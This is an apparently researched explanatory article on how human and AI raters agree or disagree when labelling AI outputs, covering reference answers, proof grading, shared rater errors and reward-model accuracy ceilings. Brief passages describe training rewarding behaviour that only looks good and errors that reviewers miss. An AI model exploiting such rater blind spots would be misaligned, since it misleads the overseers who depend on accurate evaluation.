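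Some of these failures may come from the reversed criteria. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors should fail both. But when the researchers kept the criterion the same and compared a response written to meet it with one written to violate it, Qwen still gave the expected pair of verdicts only 38% of the time. Larger models probably do better, but this test is easy to run before using any AI rater.

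Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. They see this as a sign that wording biases the rater, but it is weaker evidence than the reversal test because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The HealthBench physicians' verdicts also varied by criterion, so a classifier could probably have predicted some of those too.

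Negative criteria can confuse stronger models too. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. In a trial by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the response should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. Developers can avoid this by rewording the criterion as "asks the user for more information" and giving it a negative weight.

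### Training and calibration

Even a carefully worded rubric relies on unstated conventions, which human raters usually learn in training. Under the scoring instructions for the school essays that Huynh and colleagues used, raters refer to anchor papers, which are real student essays that a committee chose to illustrate each score. For one essay topic, each middle score has three anchor papers, one each from the upper, middle and lower part of its range, so that raters can see where the score begins and ends. For another topic, raters must ignore spelling and grammar because the students had only 45 minutes to write a first draft. A rater with only a general description of good writing might have taken off points for those mistakes.

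Supervisors can then check whether the training worked by mixing responses that experts have already scored into the raters' work. Borowiec and Castle distinguish this test of accuracy from agreement between raters. Both are necessary, because raters who trained together may share the same misunderstanding. Repeating the check during a long project also shows whether raters have started to apply the criteria differently.

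Few studies separate the effect of training from that of the rubric. Jonsson and Svingby's conclusion covers rubrics that came with examples or training, and agreement on HelpSteer2 scores rose after Nvidia clarified the guidelines and removed some raters at the same time. The veterinary exams described earlier come closer to doing so, because new and experienced raters used the same two scoring forms. Switching from the checklist to the global scale raised reliability by 0.28 for new raters and by 0.10 for experienced ones. Experienced raters' reliability was higher than new raters' by 0.34 with the checklist and by 0.16 with the global scale. Experience is not the same as training, and each group had only six raters. But the larger gain for new raters fits an experiment by Wu and Quinn, cited by Huynh and colleagues, in which concrete examples improved accuracy for people who lacked relevant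 knowledge.

A developer could separate the effect of the rubric's wording from the effect of rater training by training half the raters, giving the new rubric to half of the trained raters and half of the untrained ones, and having everyone score the same responses. Trained raters may still differ widely in severity, as the TestDaF examiners did.

AI raters usually get the rubric without the training that human raters receive. This may be why the AI raters in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did worse when the meaning of a score depended on conventions. For example, human raters judged one set of essays by English learners against other learners' essays. An AI rater that reads "strong command of language" literally may compare them with the writing of fluent adults. The researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as a general tendency to avoid top scores. Adding anchor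 papers and the trainers' notes to the AI rater's instructions would directly test whether missing conventions are the problem.

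## Grading against a reference answer

A reference answer gives raters a shared standard without a list of criteria. They judge how closely a response matches the reference rather than how good it is, which leaves less room for their own ideas of a good answer. They should therefore agree more, but their labels also depend on which reference they saw.

Suppose a fan and a box of silica gel dry wet phones equally well, and raters A and B score two responses out of 5:

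| Response | No reference (A, B) | Reference recommends a fan (A, B) | Reference recommends silica gel (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fan | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Use silica gel | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

Without a reference answer, grader A prefers the response that uses a fan, and grader B prefers the one that uses silica gel. With either reference answer, they agree completely, but they choose whichever response uses the same method as the reference.

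The choice of reference is therefore a facet (a source of variation in scores), like the choice of rater. A very detailed reference may be hard to match and lower every score, as a severe rater does. A reference can also favour particular responses, as in the table, and this reference-by-response interaction changes how the responses rank.

In the earlier five-rater example, the response component was 0.40 and the remainder was 0.50. Suppose a reference cuts the remainder to 0.20 but adds a reference-by-response component of 0.25. The reliability for ranking responses to one prompt then depends on whether another reference would have been just as acceptable:

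| Design | Only this reference counts | Other references would be as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, no reference | – | 0.44 |
| 1 rater with a reference | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 5 raters, no reference | – | 0.80 |
| 5 raters sharing one reference | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 5 raters, each with a different reference | – | 0.82 |

Agreement between raters who share a reference reflects the middle column. That column is correct if a question has one right answer, because every good reference contains the same answer. If many answers are acceptable, five raters who share a reference appear highly reliable, at 0.94, but their average is less reliable than if they had seen no reference.

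### Reference bias in translation

Translation is a good test of this effect because a sentence usually has several correct translations. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences and four professional translations of each sentence as references. Twenty English speakers rated from 1 to 5 how much of a reference's meaning each machine translation expressed. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different set of references. Five more raters, who knew Chinese, compared the machine translations with the original sentences instead.

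| Pairs of raters | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Different references | 0.163 | 0.330 |
| Same reference | 0.197 | 0.373 |
| Chinese original, no reference | 0.190 | 0.336 |

The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters towards translations that make similar choices. But sharing a reference raised agreement very little, and raters who worked from the Chinese original agreed nearly as often. The researchers also picked the sentences whose references differed most in their similarity to the machine translation, so the effect on ordinary sentences may be smaller.

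One of their examples suggests another explanation. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" scored 3.4 against the reference "But all this is beyond your control", but only 2.0 against "However, not everything is up to you to decide". The second reference implies that some things are up to you, so its meaning differs from the translation's. Raters who gave a 2 may have correctly judged how well the translation matched a loose reference.

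In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) found mistakes in the confidence intervals behind the original conclusion. The published intervals were too narrow because they covered far less than the stated 99% of the resampled results. The resampling had other faults, such as drawing only 20 pairs of raters at a time and drawing them without replacement. With standard intervals, the difference between 0.163 and 0.197 could be due to chance.

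The references probably made scores higher or lower overall, unless the groups differed in some other way, though the evidence that they changed the order is weak. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 0.76. Based on the published differences between individuals, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between four such groups. The same reanalysis dismisses the 0.76 gap because individual raters who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97. This comparison is unfair, since each group average covers five raters and should vary much less than one person's average.

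Ma, Graham and colleagues then ran a better test of the order. Professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing the reference. The corrected version differs from the machine translation only where the machine made a mistake, so scoring against it can't penalise correct but unusual wording. Crowdworkers scored the translations once against an ordinary reference and once against the corrected version, with at least 15 ratings per translation each time. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 translations from English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic score that counts word sequences shared with a reference, correlated with the scores based on corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588.

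The researchers report no significant evidence of reference bias. Based on the correlations, random error and the choice of reference together account for at most 22% of the variance in the reference-based Chinese scores and 27% in the Spanish ones. Because the researchers standardised the scores, the test could not detect references that raise or lower all scores.

Each language pair also had one clear outlier, a good translation with a low score. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "sincero" (sincere), and the researchers considered both correct. Two such scores in 170 hardly affect an evaluation of a whole system, but if used as training labels, they would penalise good translations.

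### Reference solutions for mathematical proofs

A proof is either valid or not, but graders also have to decide how much credit an incomplete one deserves. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested whether a reference solution helps. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Six AI raters then scored proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. A marking scheme divides the seven points among the steps of a proof and states the penalty for common gaps. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores, in points:

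| AI rater | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution helped every AI rater, but the marking scheme helped more, and adding the solution to the scheme improved only o3. A solution shows what a complete proof looks like, but not how many points to give a partial one.

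Much of the improvement came from the AI raters becoming less lenient. With neither aid, all six gave higher scores than the experts, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With both aids, o3's average score matched the experts' almost exactly, but its ranking of the proofs improved only a little (tau rose from 0.44 to 0.50). DeepSeek-R1's ranking improved much more, with tau rising from 0.10 to 0.45 when it had the marking scheme.

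These figures may overstate the gain in accuracy, because the experts used the same marking schemes, so an AI rater given the scheme matches them partly by applying the same rules. Gemini wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. Having a solution to work from may explain why these schemes were much better than the rubrics in *RubricBench*, which missed about half or more of the human criteria.

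The human graders, who had practised together beforehand, gave scores within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them graded. With both aids, o3 gave scores within one point of the experts' on 76.5% of proofs, compared with 49.5% with neither. Agreement within a point is easy to reach when most proofs fail. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a different set of graded proofs, from the MathArena website, always guessing the most common grade would be within one point 56% of the time.

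Proofs can also be valid without resembling the reference. The ProofBench experts were told to use the marking scheme as a guide and to credit other valid approaches. *QEDBENCH* (2026) required its 48 expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof. Such instructions reduce the reference's effect on grades, but they also bring back some of the rater judgment that the reference was supposed to replace.

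Mahdavi's team chose the reference to fit the response. Their system collects many solutions to a problem from an online forum, groups similar ones, and selects the group closest to the proof it is grading. It then divides seven points among the main steps of that group's solution. A student who uses an unusual method is therefore less likely to lose points for it. However, two proofs of the same theorem may have different marking schemes, and one scheme may be more generous than the other. The team reports that the system's scores were closer to human grades than scores given without references, which were too high for weak proofs.

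An AI grader may not be accurate enough for published results, even with a reference solution and grading guidelines. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes such a grader but relies on human experts for its main findings.

### AI raters with correct and incorrect references

A reference matters most when the AI rater couldn't have answered the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human experts judged whether 1,200 responses from six models were correct. The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs, measured by kappa:

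| Task | Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct response of two | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose the correct response of two | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Judge one response | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Judge one response | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o could not answer a question, using its own attempt as a reference did not help it grade, and may have made it less accurate in the paired task. A human-written reference answer solved most of the problem. With one, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded the questions it could not answer more accurately than GPT-4o, working without a reference, graded those GPT-4o could not answer.

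The experts had the human answers too, so some of the improvement could come from sharing a reference rather than from better judgment. To check whether human authorship mattered, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across five AI raters, using only the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. Most of the benefit came from having a correct answer, whoever wrote it. A developer can save time by having people check model-written references instead of writing references from scratch.

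Checking reference answers is essential, because agreement fell to a kappa of 0.21 when people edited the references to contain errors. Such errors also occur in real benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning references, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Three human raters judged each response against a reference answer, with strict instructions to fail any response that contained an error. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses. Krumdick's team excluded the 14% without a clear consensus, so the figures for AI raters cover the easier cases.

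AI raters may also ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones, such as another person's name. They then tested whether 13 AI raters would accept answers that matched the new reference and reject answers that matched the old one. The results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen wrong references were:

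| AI rater | Followed the original reference | Followed the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A rater that rejected every answer would score 50%. Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the wrong reference. When the wrong reference was plausible, GPT-4o followed it 77.1% of the time, which may explain why the subtly wrong references in Krumdick's study misled AI raters so badly. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and for Qwen3 with reasoning suggest that reasoning models largely solve this problem. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more capable models don't solve it, since larger models often did no better than smaller ones.

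Following the reference is only useful if the reference is right. If the facts have changed since a rater was trained, relying on what it learned then will lead it to mark correct answers wrong, even with an up-to-date reference. A rater that follows an outdated reference will make the same mistake. As AI raters get better at following references, errors in the references become more likely to produce wrong labels.

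### What counts as a match

Even with a correct reference, raters have to decide how closely a response must match it. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs raters to fail "December" if the reference is "December 20", but to pass "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is correct. Without such a rule, two raters could read the same reference differently.

An unclear grading rule can bias a whole evaluation. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of the researchers judged responses using official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed very well (kappa 0.88), though nobody measured their agreement without these aids. An AI rater matched the human verdict on 88.3% of responses, but nearly all its errors were too strict. It failed 15% of the responses that people passed, and passed only 3% of those they failed. Many of the responses it wrongly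 failed were accurate but less specific than it required. It scored the tested system as right 62% of the time, compared with 72% under human grading.

Raters can also agree on what an answer is missing but disagree on how many marks to deduct for it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that left out the decisive section of the law. One human examiner gave it 1 for that reason, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Three AI raters scored it between 5.5 and 6, and all noted that it didn't cite the section. A marking scheme with a fixed penalty for the omission might have settled this disagreement, but a reference answer would not have.

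Developers can test how an AI rater uses a reference by giving it answers whose scores they can predict. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has three AI raters score the reference solution, the reference solution for a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The correct reference solution should score near the top and the other two answers near the bottom. If the solution for a different case scores well, the rater is probably rewarding legal style instead of comparing content.

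### Many good answers, and better ones

A reference answer can make grading worse when it is only one of many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked AI raters to find errors in text. A reference helped with questions that had a single answer. With news summaries, the raters did much better when they could see the original article. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of reported errors that are real), probably because a summary leaves out most of the article and raters mistook true details for errors when the reference didn't mention them. With the reference summary alone, an AI rater was no better at telling good text from bad than with neither document (balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 with neither, where guessing gives 0.5).

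It makes sense to show raters the source when one exists. Fomicheva and Specia recommend the same for translation, though this requires raters who know both languages. Many chatbot requests have no source to check against. Leaving out the reference answer for these requests creates another problem, because AI raters tend to be generous when they see a response alone. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), their scores bunched near the top of the scale and changed between runs.

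Using several references doesn't always help. *BLEUBERI* (2025) trained models to write responses that share word sequences with a reference. A model trained on references from one mixed collection, half written by strong AI models and half taken from existing datasets with human answers, did better than a model trained on references from five sources, including that collection. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that simply adding references did not bring BLEU closer to human judgments of high-quality translations. Both results suggest that a few excellent references can be more useful than many ordinary ones, but they concern automatic word matching and may not apply to raters who compare meaning.

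Adding more references doesn't help when the response is better than all of them. Suppose the reference says to switch the phone off and use a fan, and a response adds a correct warning against charging it wet. The rule from *Judging the Judges* would pass this response with or without the warning. A rater who scores by similarity may mark the better response down for the addition. Such labels don't reward a model for improving on the reference, which becomes a serious limit once the model writes better answers than the people or models that supplied the references. Asking raters whether the response is better or worse than the reference removes this limit, but brings back the disagreements that come with overall preferences.

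## What agreement between raters cannot show

High agreement between raters is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because raters can share mistakes. Five raters given the same faulty reference answer may all make the same error. Even without a reference, people tend to like the same things and miss the same flaws. They may all favour long or confident answers, or all lack the knowledge to spot an error. When raters disagree, some of the disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, though developers often treat it as noise to average away.

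### Errors that raters share

Suppose every rater gives longer responses higher scores, and length has nothing to do with quality. Differences in quality have a variance of 0.20, the shared liking for length adds 0.20, and each rater's own errors add 0.60. Reliability coefficients count both quality and length as signal, because both make raters agree:

| Raters per response | Reliability | Share of variance that reflects quality |
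|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Adding raters averages out their individual errors but not the error they share. Almost any developer would be satisfied with a reliability of 0.93, yet less than half of the variance in these scores reflects quality. The developer could not detect this from the labels alone, because they would look the same if the whole 0.40 reflected quality. Detecting it would require outside information, such as the scores raters give to a short response and a padded version of it.

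The UK AI Security Institute paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five weaknesses in human supervision of AI. Three can lead raters to make the same errors: biased judgment, limited attention, and difficulty checking work beyond their own expertise. Limited counterfactual reasoning could do so too. The fifth, contested values, makes raters disagree without any of them being wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that developers train people's errors of judgment into AI systems, and so reward behaviour that only looks good.

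Majority votes can make a shared weakness worse. Suppose each rater has a 95% chance of catching an obvious error and a 10% chance of catching a subtle one. Two raters will agree on 82% of the responses with a subtle error, almost always because both missed it. A majority vote of five raters would catch nearly all the obvious errors but fewer than 1% of the subtle ones, compared with 10% for a single rater.

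The errors that raters miss are also mostly subtle. If one rater checks the 100 responses, about 4 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones get through, so the subtle share of errors rises from 20% to 82%. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts that training on human approval will have this effect on AI-written safety research, leaving mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

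They worry most about tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and that people systematically misjudge. People are good at recognising a bus in a picture, even though that task has no clear criteria either. Deciding whether an experiment shows that a model is honest is much harder. Their historical example is the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Those physicists would have agreed with one another, and the consensus changed only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

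Bowkis and colleagues conclude that on such tasks human approval does not indicate correctness. This is too strong if raters are right more often than they are wrong. In the example above, one rater's check removed 78 of the 100 errors, so approval was still useful evidence, though poor evidence about subtle errors. Bowkis and colleagues present an argument and don't measure how often experts share a mistake, which probably varies a lot between fields.

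Measuring shared error requires cases where the right answer is known from another source. In the translation study by Ma, Graham and colleagues, professional corrections provided those answers and showed that a mistaken reference had caused a low score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using tasks that only experts can check and finished research projects whose results the AI has not seen.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses recorded outcomes to label which of two decisions in a long task was better. Human reviewers first chose between the decisions without knowing how they had turned out, then chose again after reading summaries of the outcomes. In the second round, 170 of 172 clear judgments matched the label. This agreement is unsurprising because the reviewers had just read which decision led to the better result. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which decision would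 turn out better, and a sensible decision can also turn out badly by chance. A developer looking for shared errors should count how often reviewers agreed on the worse option in the first round.

AI raters can agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, three times the kappa between two human raters, but agreed only weakly with either person.

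### Four sources of disagreement

When raters disagree, at least one of them must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to test whether it does. They divide disagreement into four sources:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Instance difficulty | In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", either the bird or the cage could be the talker |
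| Annotator bias | A rater without medical knowledge keeps marking a true claim about vitamin D as false |
| Situational noise | A distracted rater marks a true claim about Venus as false after getting it right earlier |
| Relational alignment | Two raters consistently accept each other's interpretations, while a third rejects them |

Annotator bias includes severity, and situational noise is the same as occasion noise. Relational alignment is a pattern in the rater-by-response interaction that appears when some raters interpret items in similar ways.

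The framework cannot detect shared errors. In its formula, an item's true label and its difficulty are separate terms, but both are the same for every rater, so the labels reveal only their combined effect. If a confusing item leads all the raters to the same wrong label, that label will look correct. For subjective questions, Chew and colleagues replace the single true label with one for each rater:

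rater's own truth = shared truth + rater's stable difference in interpretation

They tested the framework on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the VariErr dataset, four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The statistical model for these judgments is:

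log-odds of acceptance = average + item + labeller + judge + labeller–judge pair

If there is one shared truth, the item component should be much larger than the other three, because everyone struggles with the same items and otherwise behaves alike. If each rater has their own truth, the labeller and pair components should be much larger than the item component. The results were:

| Component | Variance |
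|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 |
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |

These figures fit neither pattern. Chew and colleagues nevertheless favour individual truths, partly because the judge component is so large. But that component only shows that some judges accepted explanations more readily than others, not that they disagreed about which explanations were better. The estimate is also rough because there were only four judges.

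The pair component is more relevant, but in four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own labels. If the odds of accepting an explanation were about three times higher when people had written it themselves, that alone would produce a component of 0.23, even if no two raters thought alike.

In a separate analysis, Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. The odds of raters rejecting their own labels were 0.68 times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. This suggests that raters who disagreed with others often had a stable interpretation of their own. However, the definition of ambiguity may have contributed to the result. An item counted as ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it, and a label is less likely to be accepted if the rater who gave it rejects it.

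The data therefore show that some items were hard and some judges were strict, but give weaker evidence of lasting differences in interpretation. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also agree because they share training, expertise or a mental shortcut. They recommend clearer instructions when there is one correct answer, and keeping the full spread of labels when there are several, since a single consensus label would hide the differences.

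### Asking the same rater again

With one label per rater, a lasting difference of opinion looks the same as inconsistency. Suppose three groups of raters compare pairs of responses. Each rater has a stable view of every pair but sometimes picks the other response by accident:

| Pairs on which two raters' views differ | Chance of an accidental choice | Different raters agree | Same rater repeats their choice |
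|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| 22% | 10% | 68% | 82% |
| 0% | 20% | 68% | 68% |

All three groups have the same agreement rate and differ only in the last column. If people agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with each other's, there is no sign of stable differences between them. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time. If different people had also agreed on about 68% of those pairs, individual inconsistency alone could have explained the disagreement.

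The VariErr data don't allow this comparison. The analysis by Chew and colleagues includes two "trials" per label, but these are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the explanation into account. The later round is closer to a repeat, but people only judged whether their old explanations made sense and didn't label the sentences again. Someone might accept an old explanation and still choose a different label.

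Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

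The researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings, and the classification depends on the researchers' view of which content people could have opinions about.

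Wording can also change answers. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. The ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave a score of 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Ghafouri's team attributes this difference to the wording, but the rater may not have known enough about reactors to recognise the second request as dangerous. The team also recommends testing whether preferences change with the order of the options, an effect known from older psychological research.

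Removing inconsistent raters may skew the remaining labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. But the scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone with moderate views. The filter might therefore discard moderate opinions along with careless ratings.

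Repeated labels also can't show whether two consistent raters hold different opinions or interpret the criterion differently. One may think "helpful" means informative while the other thinks it means emotionally supportive, and each will give the same labels again next week. If the developer meant informative, clearer instructions would fix the problem. Asking raters to explain some of their labels, as VariErr did, is a simple way to tell these apart.

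### Preferences between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so partners couldn't raise the agreement rate just by persuading each other.

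| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Researchers usually agreed about as often as they would have by guessing. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall, and afterward they clearly agreed only when they were confident in their preferences. The last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

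The discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the recorded disagreements by cause. They report that 32% came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier research, which more time or background reading might have resolved. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Someone is probably wrong in these cases, but nobody yet knows who. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which is closer to a real difference of opinion.

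The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The "correct" answer to each is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Across 85 pairs, other researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

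An agreement rate of 77% limits how well any model can score on these labels. If the researchers share a common view and each preference has the same chance of matching it, that chance would have to be about 87% to produce this rate. Around 12 of the 92 labels would then contradict the common view, and a model that always predicted that view would score only about 87%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, so it must have done badly on the other 18. The team found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. So some of the gap between models and researchers seems to come from applying a different criterion. The other models' scores, the lowest of which was about 41%, were all close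 enough to 50% to be explained by guessing. With so few pairs, a score below 50% could be bad luck, or it could be because the model consistently favors something the researchers don't.

These labels are good enough to show that the best model's preferences differ from the researchers', but 92 pairs are too few to rank models whose scores are close. The labels also don't show which proposals would lead to useful research. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal alone and four more to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

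A model can match human raters more often than they match each other without having better judgment. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists agreed with each other 61% of the time, and reward models trained on their preferences exceeded that figure. A model can do this by learning what most scientists prefer. If 73% of scientists prefer proposal A, two chosen at random will agree about 61% of the time, but a model that always picks A will match 73% of them. It will repeat any mistake the majority makes. To find out whether the majority is right, someone would have to carry out some of the proposals the majority rejected.

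## What low agreement does to a reward model

A reward model trained on preferences can't distinguish a rater's mistake from a difference of opinion, or quality from a bias that all the raters share. Mistakes, differences of opinion and shared biases distort the reward in different ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater's chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

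gap = reward of A − reward of B

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −log P(response the rater chose)

If the gap is 0, the loss is 0.69 whichever response the rater chose. If the gap is 2, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chose A and 2.13 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. If 70% of raters choose A, the best gap is log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85, because the formula then gives A a 70% chance. If 95% choose A, the best gap is 2.94. The gap therefore reflects the share of raters who prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it.

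### The ceiling on accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the response that a rater chose. Disagreement between raters limits this figure. Suppose a share m of raters choose the more popular response in a pair. Even a perfect reward model can match a randomly chosen rater only with probability m. Two random raters agree with probability a = m² + (1 − m)², and solving for m gives:

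m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Over a dataset, the agreement rate A is the average of a, and the ceiling on accuracy is the average of m. If every pair is equally contested, the ceiling is (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. If some pairs are more contested than others, the ceiling is lower for the same A, because m rises more and more slowly as a increases. The ceiling is never below A, because m is never below a.

OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 0.73 and 0.84. The exact value depends on the mix of pairs:

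| Pairs in the dataset | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All split 84 to 16 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Half split 95 to 5, half split 67 to 33 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A reward model with 75% accuracy could thus have a lot of room to improve, or it could already exceed what is possible with these raters, which would suggest an error in the test. Developers can narrow the range of possible ceilings by collecting many labels on a small sample of pairs. The ceiling assumes that the reward model has no information about who gave each label, and a model with that information could exceed it.

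### Why high accuracy is not enough

A reward model with accuracy close to the ceiling can still make errors that matter. Suppose labels split 84 to 16 on every pair, so the ceiling is 84%, and the model's accuracy is 80%. Its expected accuracy is 84% on pairs it ranks with the majority and 16% on the rest, so the rest must be about 6% of pairs. Training moves the language model towards responses that earn a high reward, so these errors may be much more common in the trained model's responses than in the test.

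Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which reward-model accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the accuracy of the resulting language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that, for the same number of comparisons, accuracy better predicts best-of-N results when the test covers more responses per prompt. (Best-of-N means generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.) The extra responses made no clear difference to how well accuracy predicted results for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

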